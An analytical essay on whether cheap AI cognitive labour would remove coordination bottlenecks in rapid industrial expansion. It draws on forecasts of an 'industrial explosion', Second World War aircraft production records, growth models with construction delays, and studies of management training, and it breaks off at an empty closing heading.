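# Whether abundant AI planning and engineering would remove coordination bottlenecks in rapid industrial expansion

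## The claim that cheap AI thinking would speed up industrial expansion

In manufacturing, a ramp is a planned, rapid rise in the output of a product or a whole industry, including building any new capacity it needs. Countries ramp up munitions production in wartime, and companies ramp up production of a car model or a vaccine. A ramp takes time partly because it requires thinking. Somebody has to design the product, work out how to make it, order the parts, direct the people and decide what to do when something goes wrong. AI systems now do some of this work cheaply, and several forecasters infer that industry could soon expand far faster than it has before. Others doubt that a shortage of thinking was ever the main limit on how fast factories could expand.

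A hypothetical factory has to start making pumps. It has two hundred workers, enough machine tools, and steel in the yard. But the drawing of the pump housing is out of date, nobody has decided which of two firms will supply the bearings, and the foremen have no schedule for which parts to cut first. The machines stand idle because of a coordination bottleneck, which means that labour, machines and materials are available but late or bad decisions, plans or agreements cause a delay. The factory lacks cognitive labour, which is work that people do by thinking and communicating, such as managing, designing, scheduling and negotiating. If an AI system could update the drawing, choose the supplier and write the schedule in an afternoon, production would start sooner.

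Throughput is the number of finished units per unit of time, here pumps per week. Lead time is the time from ordering or starting something until it is ready to use, such as eleven weeks for a batch of castings. The binding constraint is the limit that currently sets the pace, so relaxing any other limit changes nothing. In the pump factory, the binding constraint today is the missing drawing. Once it arrives, the constraint may be the castings, and then a second drawing would not help. Most of the disagreement about AI and industry is over which limit was binding in real ramps, and how soon the next one would have become binding.

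### The tenfold estimate

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) give the most explicit numbers on the optimistic side in *The Industrial Explosion*, a note from the research organisation Forethought. They hypothesise that automated industry would build more automated industry, so that physical output would grow at an accelerating rate. They expect three stages: AI-directed human labour, then robot factories that run without people, then nanotechnology.

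AI-directed human labour is the stage that bears on coordination. Workers carry phones or other sensors, and an AI system watches what they do and gives each one specific advice in real time. It uses the same data to find improvements for whole factories, and on complicated projects it tracks everybody's progress and adjusts the plan. Because this stage needs only advances in cognitive capabilities, not better robots, Davidson and Hadshar think it would probably come first and could in principle spread quickly, though they add that human adaptability and regulation would affect the pace.

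They put the gain in physical output at about ten times, from three sources.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2x | Studies of mostly manual jobs, in which a worker three standard deviations above the mean produces 1.6 to 1.9 times the mean |
| Better-run organisations | about 3x | Papers on differences between firms, in which a gain of two standard deviations means 1.7 to 3.7 times the productivity |
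| More manual workers | about 2x | A judgement that many people would switch from cognitive to manual work |

The factors multiply to 12, which the authors round down. Hadshar and Davidson's June 2025 summary of *The Industrial Explosion* on the forum LessWrong adds a time scale, "within a few years". They call the piece a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. Even their own inputs give a wide range of results. If the manual workforce doubles, and the best workers are 1.5 to 2 times as productive as the mean (the range they give in the text), the low ends of the factors' ranges multiply to about 5 and the high ends to about 15.

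Multiplying the gains also assumes that they are independent, which they may not be. A well-run firm is partly a firm whose workers perform well, so some of the same improvement could be counted twice. The threefold figure comes from comparing firms that already differ, not from giving an ordinary firm better management and measuring the result. Davidson and Hadshar do credit AI with only two standard deviations of improvement between firms, compared with three between workers, because good firms also have better physical equipment, which AI would be slow to improve without advanced robotics.

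Readers argued that the estimate could be too low or too high. The LessWrong comment thread on *The Industrial Explosion* includes David Manheim's objection that *The Industrial Explosion* assumes worker productivity is normally distributed, which makes the estimate too low if a few workers are many times better than average. Benjamin Todd replied that studies mostly find normally distributed output, except in relatively elite knowledge work. Another reader doubted that the manual workforce could double quickly, because manual workers already far outnumber knowledge workers worldwide and many knowledge workers might prefer to live on benefits.

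Carl Shulman had made a similar argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, with a premise that strengthens the claim. He said that even in a sophisticated factory, workers spend most of their time looking at things or deciding what to change, and only a limited part of it on manual motion. If that is right, most factory-floor work is cognitive, as engineering design is. An untrained person could follow an AI's instructions through a smartphone and headset, and most of what skilled workers are now paid for would become cheap. As a precedent, Shulman cited the American conversion to military production in the Second World War, which took several years without superhuman management. He imagined a similar conversion of the car industry, which, judging by the mass of machinery it produces, could make a billion human-sized robots a year.

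Shulman spoke of gains of "5x/10x", but he based them on raising typical workers around the world to the productivity of rich countries. He called this a naive view that ignores the delay in building new tools for the workers. This is a large qualification, because that delay may be most of the problem in a rapid expansion.

Other forecasts share the premise that thinking will become abundant. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) extrapolates the trends of the past decade for another ten years and gets ten billion times as much effective compute. That would be enough to make today's automatable cognitive work a commodity even if the most advanced systems stopped improving, and any cognitive tasks that still needed people would then become the economic bottlenecks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes AIs designing robots and managing the people who build them, but expects a relatively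 gradual start because the first sophisticated robots need human builders. The growth model in Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) covers a later stage, when production uses no human labour.

### Three other explanations for slow ramps

If the optimists are right that planning and engineering limited past industrial expansions, the records should show machines standing idle while work waited for engineers or managers, and throughput rising when more of them arrived and nothing else changed. Each of the three rival hypotheses predicts something different.

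Under the physical hypothesis, ramp-ups were slow because machines, materials, energy, buildings or workers ran short, or because some steps, such as the hardening of concrete, cannot go faster. Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer, applies this view to weapons in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He argues that once AI makes intelligence abundant, the things that matter are laboratories, production lines, test ranges and the networks that carry data back from the battlefield. An AI system can draft and simulate a new aircraft very quickly, but somebody still has to reconfigure the assembly line and test the prototype. The hypothesis would be supported by a factory whose machines already ran nearly all hours while finished plans waited, so that adding planners did not change throughput but adding machines raised it.

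Davidson and Hadshar guess that resources will not be the limit. They argue that shortages have never capped economic growth because people found substitutes, used less or improved their mining, but they call the question an important area for further research. Their argument is reasonable over decades but weaker for an expansion that takes two or three years, because a new mine may not open in time.

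The informational hypothesis is that planners could calculate well enough but lacked the facts. They did not know how worn a particular lathe was, how much stock a supplier held, or how an experienced welder kept a joint from cracking. Without such facts, more thinking would only have made a wrong plan more elaborate. Cases where competent planners with honest subordinates planned badly, then improved once they had fresher counts or visited the shop floor, would support this hypothesis.

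People may also have withheld facts, or known what to do and not done it. A plant manager who expects a higher target after a good year has reason to understate what the plant can make. A supplier with the only suitable press can hold out for a better price. If this incentive hypothesis is right, better planning would change little, because the people the planners depend on have their own aims. Correct records at the plant alongside false reports at headquarters would support this hypothesis. So would a jump in output after pay rules or ownership changed while the staff, machines and planning methods stayed the same.

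AI might find it easier to gather missing facts than to learn facts that people withhold. A reader argues this in a comment under Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast conversation about the industrial explosion. Market prices do some of the computing needed to settle who gets what, and they also reveal what people want and what they would accept. The commenter expects a very capable AI to do the computing fairly well, and to find out for itself what resources go into a table. But to learn what a given person would accept for a day's driving or digging, it would need either that person to reveal it or an extremely accurate model of him. The commenter makes an exception for agents whose aims are perfectly aligned, since they only have to communicate the information to each other. That exception doesn't cover separate firms bargaining over a contract.

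Several of these explanations can apply to the same ramp-up at different times. For example, a project might be short of drawings in March and short of steel in September. The historical question is then how much of the total delay each problem caused.

### Scarce planners and unlimited planners

Even if planners and engineers were scarce in past ramps, an unlimited supply of them might not have made those ramps much faster, though people often treat the two questions as one. Lavelle thinks trained human intelligence is today the hardest input to find at every step of weapons development, but he still expects physical capacity to set the pace once intelligence is abundant.

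The pump factory shows how this can be. Suppose its ramp takes 20 weeks: 6 weeks of waiting for drawings and decisions, and 14 weeks of making tools, waiting for castings and running trials, one after another. Engineers are plainly scarce there, and hiring a few would help. But if all the thinking took no time whatever, the ramp would still need 14 weeks, so it would go about 1.4 times as fast. In general, if waiting for thought takes up a share *s* of the total time, removing the wait speeds up the ramp by a factor of

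1 / (1 − *s*)

and a tenfold speed-up requires *s* to be 90%. Only waiting on the critical path counts, that is, on the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. A late drawing for a part that nobody needs until week 15 may cost nothing. Computer scientists know the formula as Amdahl's law, and one reader on LessWrong voted *The Industrial Explosion* down for leaving it out, along with the energy and raw materials whose prices would soar as robot factories bid for them.

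The formula understates how much cheap thinking could help in one respect, because it holds the 14 weeks fixed when good engineers can shorten them. They can redesign the housing so that the plant can weld it from plate instead of waiting for castings, or find a way to run two trials at once. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. In the standard model with two inputs, here thinking and machines, a σ of zero means that the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries, so thinking beyond that proportion adds nothing to output. If σ is between zero and one, unlimited thinking raises output, but only up to a ceiling set by the stock of machines. If σ is one or higher, there is no ceiling.

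So a good deal depends on σ, which is hard to estimate even with recent data. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates σ between researchers' work and computing power in AI research, using records from four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024. In the version of the model that allows for the growing size of frontier experiments, σ is about zero, so more cognitive labour might achieve little without more chips. This conclusion is highly sensitive to how the model represents research. The estimate does not carry over to factories, but the same difficulty should arise there, because the answer depends on whether the work has steps that no amount of cleverness can replace.

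### What AI can do in engineering and management in late 2026

AI systems can already do a fair amount of engineering work, provided it stays inside software. *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026) describes an agent that had to improve a magnesium stent, a small mesh tube that holds a blood vessel open, and was limited to fifteen simulations. The agent changed about 1,650 values in the stent's computer-aided design (CAD) model and reduced the target strain measure by a third, using $19 of language-model calls. Tosca, an industrial shape optimiser, achieved a reduction of only a tenth from the same starting design. *Mechanical Engineering Skills* (2026) presents a library of 33 procedures that let a Claude agent turn a request into CAD models, simulations and process plans (the operations and settings for making a part).

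Whole mechanisms are harder to design. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Actually Work?*, asked four leading models to design 46 kinds of device, from clamps to alarm clocks, and tested the designs in a physics simulation. Given one attempt at each task, the models between them solved 34 of the 46. The strongest, Fable 5.1, solved only 5 of the 15 most complex tasks, and all four did worst on devices whose parts have to engage, slide, lock and release. Detailed feedback from tests raised the number of tasks GPT-6 Astra solved from 8 to 22. The benchmark leaves out production cost, manufacturing processes and regulation, which a real industrial expansion would have to deal with.

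Agents do much worse when they have to work through a screen, as an engineer at a desk does. In *CADWorld*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents 200 mechanical design tasks to complete in the program FreeCAD using screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The best agent completed 17.5%, compared with 87% for a human expert reference. The stronger agents often produced designs that looked right but had the wrong dimensions or internal structure, so another engineer could not safely build on them. Some of this weakness may disappear once firms give agents direct access to the software, since the agents that Zhang and colleagues tested mainly wrote CAD programs and hardly looked at images.

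The evidence on management is closer to anecdote. Binder, who expects an industrial explosion once AI can do all human cognitive work, compares watching Claude run a small store to watching a child with a lemonade stand, and reports that he has failed to automate his own job. The *'tech economics' directory* of the website gwern.net lists a 2026 post titled "Why Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview Lost Money Running Andon Café" by Andon Labs, a company that puts AI agents in charge of small businesses. Newer models may well do better. Still, Davidson and Hadshar expect the largest single gain, a threefold one, to come from running organisations, and without it their other two factors multiply to only four.

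## Machines, materials and building time

Between 1939 and 1944, the weight of aircraft built each year by American industry rose about 64-fold. *McNair Paper 50*, a later account of American mobilisation, gives the number of aircraft as 5,865 in 1939 and 96,379 in 1944, about a 16-fold increase. Weight rose faster than number because the later planes were much heavier. The government paid for 89% of the investment in plant and pressed hard for speed, so money rarely limited the expansion.

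Most of the figures for the ramp come from *The Production Record* and *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, two chapters of the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. For comparison, *Machine tools and mass production in the armaments boom* (Ristuccia and Tooze, 2013) provides an index of all American metalworking, and *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* gives the growth of the whole economy.

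| What grew | From | To | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of airframes, 1940 to 1944 | 24.6 million lb | 1,101 million lb | 45 |
| Aircraft factory floor space, January 1940 to December 1943 | 13.1 million sq ft | 175.0 million sq ft | 13 |
| Aircraft workforce with suppliers, January 1940 to December 1943 | about 100,000 | almost 2,100,000 | about 21 |
| Metalworking output, 1939 to 1944 | 83 (1929 = 100) | 382 | 4.6 |
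| Gross national product, 1939 to 1944 | | | 1.5 |

The aircraft makers could grow so fast because they started small and drew on a much larger economy. The car industry stopped making passenger cars after January 1942, had about two-thirds of its machine tools on war work by June, and built well over half of the aircraft engines. An economy that tries to expand as a whole has no larger economy to draw on.

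### From machine tools to aluminium to workers

The first serious shortage was of machine tools, such as the lathes and grinders that cut metal to shape. In the spring of 1941, Curtiss-Wright, Ford, Allison and Continental Motors were all late with engines because they lacked machine tools. Martin expected to have its Omaha plant fully equipped by 1 January 1942, but by then the plant had only half of its machine tools. Firms were also waiting for drawings and special tooling, and according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, no statistic can show how much of the delay was caused by the shortage of machine tools.

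Toolmakers had to expand before other manufacturers could. Contemporary figures suggest that annual machine-tool production rose much less during the war than the fiftyfold some accounts claim. TIME's *Manufacturing*, from early 1942, puts deliveries at $200 million in 1939 and $840 million in 1941. According to TIME's *Tooling up for 44-54?*, the industry's trade association counted $775 million for 1941 and expected $1.5 billion for 1942, which would be seven and a half times the 1939 figure and ten times what the association considered a normal year. A committee of the U.S. Congress later recalled a similar rise, to more than ten times the prewar average within three years.

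The highest contemporary figure for machine tool output is fifteen times the 1939 level. The War Production Board announced it in December 1942, in a cable printed in a New Zealand newspaper, the Wairarapa Times-Age (*Machine Tools*, 1942). But the board also said that toolmakers would need nine months to fill a backlog of a little over $1 billion, which implies output of about $1.3 billion a year, or nearer seven times the 1939 level. A fiftyfold rise from 1939 would mean $10 billion a year, about five times what the board was asking toolmakers for in 1942. So the fiftyfold claim is probably wrong, unless it starts from one of the worst years of the Depression.

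Production of machine tools peaked in 1942, according to the trade magazine American Machinist, and by the end of that year the aircraft industry had most of the tools it needed. The shortage then moved to materials, above all aluminium. A single B-17 bomber used about ten tons of it. American aluminium capacity more than quadrupled between 1940 and 1943, but planners kept raising the aircraft targets. Even with enough raw metal, plants could run short of particular forms, such as forgings and high-strength sheet. In March 1942 Robert Lovett of the War Department wrote that Ford could double its daily output of one aircraft engine if it could get the aluminium.

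It isn't clear how much of this was a physical shortage. Officials at the War Production Board accused the aircraft companies of ordering badly and hoarding metal. In March 1943 Charles E. Wilson, chairman of the Aircraft Production Board, blamed the lag in production mainly on management. The Army Air Forces blamed a lack of materials, though they tended to take the manufacturers' side in such disputes. Both explanations could be partly true, since metal hoarded by one company was unavailable to the others. After the summer of 1943 aluminium held up production only in isolated cases. Factories had found better ways of working the metal, and the government had begun to allocate it centrally.

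Officials then began to worry about labour. The official historians doubt that the aircraft industry ever ran short of workers overall, because assembly lines let it use people with no experience, and it hired women and Black Americans whom employers had previously passed over. Skilled people were harder to find, and the industry needed more of them to supervise the newcomers. Many workers also left, so in 1942 manufacturers had to hire 2,100 people to add 1,000 to their workforce.

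Britain's shortages came in a different order. Floor space and equipment were always adequate, while labour ran short first and raw materials second, according to Mensforth's *Airframe Production*, a 1940s paper in the proceedings of the Institution of Mechanical Engineers. One likely reason is that Britain had been expanding its aircraft industry since 1935 and had built many of its factories before the war. The order of bottlenecks therefore seems to depend on what a country already has when rapid expansion begins.

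By 1943 the United States had more aircraft factory capacity than it could use. Few companies were running at full capacity, yet deliveries were usually behind schedule. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* attributes this to poor management and shortages of materials and labour, which kept plants from reaching full production on time. This is the best evidence in the wartime record for optimism about AI, because machines stood idle partly due to poor management. But 1943 was the third year of the ramp-up, and in 1941 even better-managed plants would still have had to wait for machine tools.

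### How long a plant took

The official history also gives average building times. A new aircraft assembly plant took 31 months from the start of construction to full operation, and produced its first acceptable plane after 18 months. Expanding a plant already in production took about 21 months. A new engine plant took 23 months. Converting a car-engine factory to aircraft engines took about as long, because making the special machinery took as long as building a new plant. By the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, no plant authorised after June 1940 to build combat planes had produced one, partly because a dispute over contract terms had delayed orders in the summer of 1940.

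These delays added up along the supply chain. TIME noted in early 1942 that most of the weapons then in use were six months old. They came from plants that had opened in 1941 and used machine tools ordered in late 1940. Tools made in 1942 would therefore produce weapons that reached the front in late 1943 or 1944.

How much could AI have shortened this? The earlier formula, 1/(1 − *s*), assumes that the thinking on the critical path comes to take no time at all. If it only becomes *k* times faster, the speed-up is

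1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

Suppose a hypothetical ramp lasts 30 months, 12 of which are thinking that has to happen before the next physical step can start, so *s* is 0.4. If AI makes the thinking twice as fast, the ramp takes 24 months. At ten times the speed it takes 19.2 months, and with infinitely fast thinking it takes 18. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first few doublings in speed. After that, even a much better AI system saves only a few weeks unless it also shortens the physical work.

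Eliminating the time spent on planning and engineering would make the average American assembly plant ten times as quick only if that work took up about 28 of its 31 months. That seems very unlikely, given how long the engine factories waited for machinery, although designing the machinery took engineering work too. The 13 months between the first acceptable plane and full operation are probably the most promising part to shorten. When that period began, the building was up and at least some of the machines were working, so more of the remaining delay could have come from training, scheduling and faults in the production process.

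### An economy with a perfect planner

Both physical limits and bad decisions slowed wartime expansion, so the record can't show how fast a well-run expansion would have been. Damon Binder's 2026 growth model addresses this by leaving out bad decisions. Binder is a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Forethought, which interviewed him on its podcast, gives his main result as an economy that doubles roughly every year.

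The model starts from American input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry to make a dollar's worth of its product, such as the steel and electricity that go into machinery. Binder adds the buildings and equipment each industry needs and how fast they wear out. He assumes that robots and AI systems replace all human workers, at a cost, and that every industry keeps its present techniques. To model the move from today's economy to a fast-growing one, he uses a version with 71 industries and holds household consumption at its current level.

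In Binder's model, a single planner decides at every moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and where to build more. The planner knows all the numbers in the tables, looks ahead over the whole period and never makes a mistake. Binder uses this planner to find the fastest path that production allows, and does not claim that anybody could run an economy this way. The planner's exact goal hardly matters if the horizon is long enough, according to a result in economics called the turnpike theorem. A planner who wants more ships and one who wants more electricity should both begin by expanding the industries that make other industries grow, such as machinery, metals and construction, and switch to the final product only near the end.

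The model assumes that planning costs nothing and takes no time, which is very useful for the question of coordination because any remaining delay must come from somewhere else. Binder tracks energy output as the best single measure of the economy's size, because everything else uses energy.

| Assumptions | Years to double energy output | Years to quadruple it |
|---|---|---|
| Plants run their present hours, new plant works at once | 4.3 | 6.2 |
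| Plants run round the clock, new plant works at once | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Plants run round the clock, half a year to build new plant | 4.1 | 6.0 |
| Plants run round the clock, one year to build new plant | 5.6 | 7.8 |

So even with a perfect planner and no need for human workers, energy output takes more than two years to double, or about four when construction time is included. Cheaper labour makes little difference. If robots and AI cost nothing, the first figure in the table falls only from 4.3 years to 4.1. Running the existing plants round the clock has a much larger effect.

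The forecast could be too slow, because Binder holds techniques fixed. When he lets industries choose from other techniques that exist or existed in the past, his central estimate for an economy that has already shifted towards machinery and metals is a doubling every four to eight months. The forecast could also be too fast. Without building delays, machinery output in the model doubles within months, whereas American toolmakers managed about one doubling a year between 1939 and 1942, even with almost unlimited demand. This is not a fair test of the model, because the toolmakers had to recruit and train people and an automated industry would not, but it is still a reason to be careful about the early months.

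Binder also expects much smaller gains from better management than Davidson and Hadshar, who allow a factor of three. He starts from evidence that a manufacturing plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs, and judges that AI could close about a third of this gap, which would raise output by roughly a sixth. Much of the disagreement is about how far differences between firms reflect things a manager can change, rather than location, pricing or data errors.

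### Why building time matters so much

Binder uses a simpler equation to show how construction delays limit growth. Suppose an economy consists of one kind of capital, *K*, which produces new capital at a rate *r* per year, and all of the new capital goes back into production. If new capital started working immediately, the economy would grow at the rate *r*. But suppose it takes *L* years to install. Then the capital that starts work today is what the economy produced *L* years ago, when it was smaller:

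d*K*/d*t* = *r* · *K*(*t* − *L*)

To find the steady growth rate *g*, suppose that *K* grows as e^(*gt*). The left side becomes *g*·e^(*gt*) and the right side becomes *r*·e^(*g*(*t* − *L*)). Dividing both by e^(*gt*) gives

*g* = *r* · e^(−*gL*)

Because *g* appears on both sides, the equation has to be solved by trial or by computer. Binder's most detailed model, with plants running round the clock, gives an *r* of 0.79 per year. Suppose AI improved designs and factory methods enough to double *r* to 1.58.

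| Time to install new capital | *g* when *r* = 0.79 | *g* when *r* = 1.58 | Increase in *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 1.58 | 100% |
| Half a year | 0.59 | 0.97 | 65% |
| Two years | 0.37 | 0.54 | 44% |

A two-year delay removes more than half of the improvement, because the better factories spend so long under construction. Building faster would then raise growth more. Starting from an *r* of 0.79 and a two-year delay, doubling the productivity of capital raises growth to 0.54, while cutting the delay to half a year raises it to 0.59.

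How much time AI could save depends largely on how much of the construction delay comes from planning and engineering. Binder reports that the best builders of large industrial plants take about six months from breaking ground to operation, while most factories take one to two years. If similar plants can differ this much, physical limits alone do not explain the slower ones, and better planning might save months. But some steps, such as curing the heat-resistant lining of a furnace, have a minimum duration however good the plan is. Binder's fastest cases also assume that regulation adds no time, which AI could not bring about just by thinking faster.

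### The cost of haste

Doing the same work in less time usually costs more, an effect economists call time-compression diseconomies. After Pearl Harbor, the Army Air Forces ordered builders to work 24 hours a day and accepted the higher costs. Some projects failed completely, including a new Higgins Aircraft plant in New Orleans that cost more than $23 million and produced two planes before the war ended.

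Haste also caused problems after the planes had left the factory. Mass production works best when the design stays the same, but crews in combat kept needing changes, such as more armour or larger fuel tanks. Stopping the assembly lines for each change would have reduced output too much. So until 1944 the factories mostly kept building standard models, and the Army Air Forces sent the finished planes to modification centres to be altered. At their peak these centres employed more than 45,000 people. Manufacturers under pressure to deliver complete planes also neglected spare parts. By the summer of 1941 the Air Corps was using about a fifth of its new planes for spare parts.

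AI might have reduced some of these costs. The Air Corps underestimated how many spare parts it would need, and a better forecast would have helped, although the original cause of the shortage was a lack of funds. AI could also have redrawn the parts and rescheduled the assembly line more quickly after each design change. But nobody could have known in 1940 which changes pilots would ask for in 1943, because much of that knowledge came from combat. These costs would matter more in a general industrial expansion than they did to the aircraft makers, because labour and metal used to rush one factory are not available to build the next.

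### Designing around shortages

Engineers can also shorten the physical work that the speed-up formula holds fixed, as they did during the war. Boeing needed 35,400 hours of labour to make a B-17 airframe in January 1943 and 18,600 a year later. Republic cut the hours for a P-47 fighter from 22,200 to 9,100 over the same year. Factories also produced much more per square foot than planners had expected, which is one reason the United States ended up with too much plant. Ristuccia and Tooze find that output in American metalworking as a whole rose faster than the stock of machinery. In 1944 the industry produced 3.8 times as much as in 1929 with 2.3 times as many workers. Ritchie, in *British Military Aircraft Production, 1935-41*, similarly concludes that British aircraft output grew both because the industry received more resources and because it used them more efficiently.

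The official American historians go further and credit new production techniques with contributing more to the growth in aircraft output than any other factor, but their own estimates don't quite support this. They think the workforce grew perhaps sixteenfold between 1940 and 1944 while output by weight grew 45-fold, so each worker produced about 2.8 times as much. Adding workers therefore contributed more than raising their productivity. In the historians' defence, the new techniques let factories use so many untrained people. Even so, output per worker rose only about threefold in four years, well short of the tenfold gain that Davidson and Hadshar expect within a few years.

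It is also hard to say how much of this gain came from engineering that AI could do in advance. Some came from practice, since workers and managers get faster as they make more of the same plane. Part of the fall in labour hours also came from new plants getting past the inefficiency of their first months. AI might shorten this learning period by simulating a production line before anyone builds it, but we can't estimate by how much from the wartime figures.

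Replacing scarce materials worked better in buildings than in aircraft. To save steel, the designers of a Chrysler plant switched to reinforced concrete, which the builders poured into large moulds that they could roll to the next section. Extra weight does little harm in a factory roof but a lot in an aircraft. When the Army Air Forces tried to develop combat and transport planes made mainly of steel and wood, the results were disappointing. They had plenty of engineers and a strong reason to succeed, but most military aircraft still needed aluminium.

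## Scarce managers and supervisors

A factory with enough machines and aluminium still needs people who can run it, and the wartime aircraft industry found supervisors harder to get than ordinary workers. The economist Edith Penrose gave a general explanation for this kind of shortage in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959). Her explanation is probably the best theoretical reason to think that AI could speed up rapid industrial expansion.

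### Why firms cannot simply hire more managers

A firm can hire experienced managers from outside, but they don't yet know its people, equipment or way of doing things. They learn this by working with the existing managers, who also have to plan the expansion and run the present business, so their time for newcomers is limited. The number of new managers a firm can absorb in one period therefore depends on how many it had at the start. Economists call this limit the Penrose effect. Once the newcomers have settled in and the plans are finished, the managers have more time and the firm can expand further.

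Some simple arithmetic shows how strong the limit can be. Suppose managers spend a share *a* of their time on the present business, and each new manager takes up *h* years of an experienced manager's time before working independently. Then the management team can grow each year by at most

(1 − *a*) / *h*

The numbers below are invented, but they show how sensitive the limit is.

| Who does the work | Time spent on present business (*a*) | Time to train a new manager (*h*) | Fastest growth |
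|---|---|---|---|
| Managers alone | 80% | half a year | 40% a year |
| AI takes over a quarter of the present work | 60% | half a year | 80% a year |
| AI also halves the training time | 60% | a quarter of a year | 160% a year |

Managers can only work on expansion in the time left over from routine work, so a modest saving on routine work can double the possible rate of growth. Comparisons of good and bad firms don't show this effect because they measure output rather than how fast a firm can grow. The saving only speeds up growth if managers' time is what limits it.

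The aircraft workforce more than doubled each year on average, well above 40% a year. One likely reason is that the car companies brought whole management teams that had already worked together, so the aircraft makers didn't have to train all the new managers themselves.

Researchers have tested the theory mainly through one prediction, set out in *Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context*. If experienced managers are the limit, a firm that grows fast in one period should slow down in the next, because those managers are overstretched. Lucini Paioni et al. (2026) find this pattern in *Acquisitive and Organic Growth in Penrose's Theory*. They repeated an earlier study by Lockett and colleagues, using a newer sample with smaller and younger firms, and past organic growth (growth by a firm's own hiring and building) again held back later organic growth. Past acquisitions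 also held it back, though less, whereas the earlier study had found that they helped immediately. The newer result makes sense if acquired firms bring their own managers but somebody still has to fit the two organisations together.

In *The managerial limit to the growth of Firms revisited*, Gander (2010) tested a different version of the idea, using American employment data for 2003 to 2006 to see whether managerial resources grow somewhat faster than firms or at the same rate. The results favoured managerial resources growing faster. This suggests that expansion needs a lot of management, but it doesn't show that a lack of managers stopped any firm from expanding.

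The slowdown after fast growth is also weaker evidence for the Penrose effect than it looks. A firm may slow down because it has filled its orders or run out of money, and more ordinary years tend to follow unusually good ones whatever managers do. The effect is probably real, but these tests don't measure how much faster firms would have grown with unlimited managers.

### Training supervisors for war production

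Studies of what happens when firms get better management come closer to an answer. The largest concerns Training Within Industry, a programme that the US government set up in August 1940 to train managers and supervisors at war contractors. It offered three courses. Job Instructions taught supervisors how to train new workers and set standard procedures, Job Relations taught them how to motivate people and handle disputes, and Job Methods taught them how to improve the way a job was done. Each course consisted of five two-hour meetings for at most ten people.

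Bianchi and Giorcelli (2021), in *The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions*, matched all 11,575 applicant firms to their accounts from 1935 to 1955. These firms were expanding production under difficult conditions. More than half had to start making products from a different industry, and on average they lost 23% of their workers to the draft.

Only 6,056 of the applicants received any training, so Bianchi and Giorcelli could compare them with the rest. The programme did not choose firms at random, but each instructor taught only one course in one small area, usually where he or she lived, so a firm's chance of training depended largely on which instructors were available nearby. Before the programme, trained and untrained firms were similar, and their sales and productivity followed the same trends.

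The main estimates compare firms that took one course with firms that took none. Sales of the trained firms were 5.3% higher within a year, 21.7% higher at the peak in the eighth year and 16% higher in the tenth. Their total factor productivity, which is output relative to all inputs, rose by 6% within a year and 27% after ten. Productivity rose more than sales partly because the trained firms used fewer parts and materials bought from others. In a rapid expansion that is short of materials, this saving could be as useful as extra output. Suppliers and customers of the trained firms also became more productive, apparently because they picked up the same practices.

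Lima, Moeller and colleagues (2023), in a comment with the same title, reproduced the main results and found that they held under other statistical methods. They used the data that Bianchi and Giorcelli supplied, so they checked the analysis more than the records. Ten years later, 90% of the trained firms were still in business, compared with 64% of the others, which seems a surprisingly large difference for a few ten-hour courses. The main estimates cover only firms that survived the whole period. Bianchi and Giorcelli tried to allow for this by dropping the top or bottom quarter of trained firms, and the estimates changed little.

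The programme was itself short of people who could teach. Instructors needed a fifty-hour course, also in small classes, and to save time each learned to teach only one of the three subjects. The whole organisation had 415 staff at its peak in July 1944. Only 8% of the firms it eventually trained had received a course by the end of 1942, so most of the training came after the worst shortage of machine tools had passed. The kind of problem Penrose had described inside a firm slowed a national programme meant to relieve it.

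An AI system could probably have removed this bottleneck, because the courses taught accepted principles from a standard manual and a chatbot could have taught them to every applicant in 1941. But the immediate gain would have been modest. If the 48% of applicants that received no training had also sold 5.3% more within a year, sales across all applicants would have risen by about 2.5%. Taking all three courses might have added more, and starting two years earlier would have given the larger long-term effects time to appear before the war ended.

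### Management experiments in Italy and India

Under the Marshall Plan, the United States paid for Italian managers to visit American firms and offered subsidised loans for American machines. Firms in five Italian regions had already applied when the US government unexpectedly cut the programme's budget in 1952, and only those in one small province of each region could still take part. Giorcelli (2019), in *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers*, measures the programme's effects by comparing the firms that could still take part with firms that had applied for the same help but missed out because of their location.

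*How management practices drive firms' performance in the long run*, her own account of the study in Microeconomic Insights, reports that firms that sent managers to America were 15% more productive within a year and 49.3% more productive after fifteen years. More than 90% of them adopted the American practices within three years, including regular maintenance and tracking of orders. Firms that received only machines improved gradually for about ten years and then levelled off. Firms that received both gained more than the two separate effects added together, so management and machinery complemented each other.

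The evidence from India covers only seventeen firms but comes from a randomised experiment. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues gave free management consulting to randomly chosen plants of large textile firms and compared them with plants that received none. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year through better quality and efficiency and lower stocks, and within three years the firms had opened more plants. Most owners had failed to adopt these management practices earlier because they lacked information about them.

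If better practices were so profitable, well-run firms should have expanded and driven out the others. Bloom and colleagues suggest that limits on managers' time prevented this, so well-run firms in India seem to have faced something like the Penrose effect.

| Programme | Source | Productivity within a year | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Within Industry, United States, 1940–45 | Bianchi and Giorcelli | +6% | +27% after 10 years |
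| Visits to American firms, Italy, 1952–58 | Microeconomic Insights | +15% | +49% after 15 years |
| Consulting for textile plants, India | Bloom and colleagues | +17% | Follow-up measured practices, not productivity |

All three studies find that management causes firms to produce more, which comparisons of good and bad firms could not establish. But the American and Italian figures come from company accounts in dollars and lire, so a firm that learned to charge higher prices would look more productive without making more goods. The later gains also came too slowly to help in an expansion lasting two or three years.

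### A threefold gain or a gain of one-sixth

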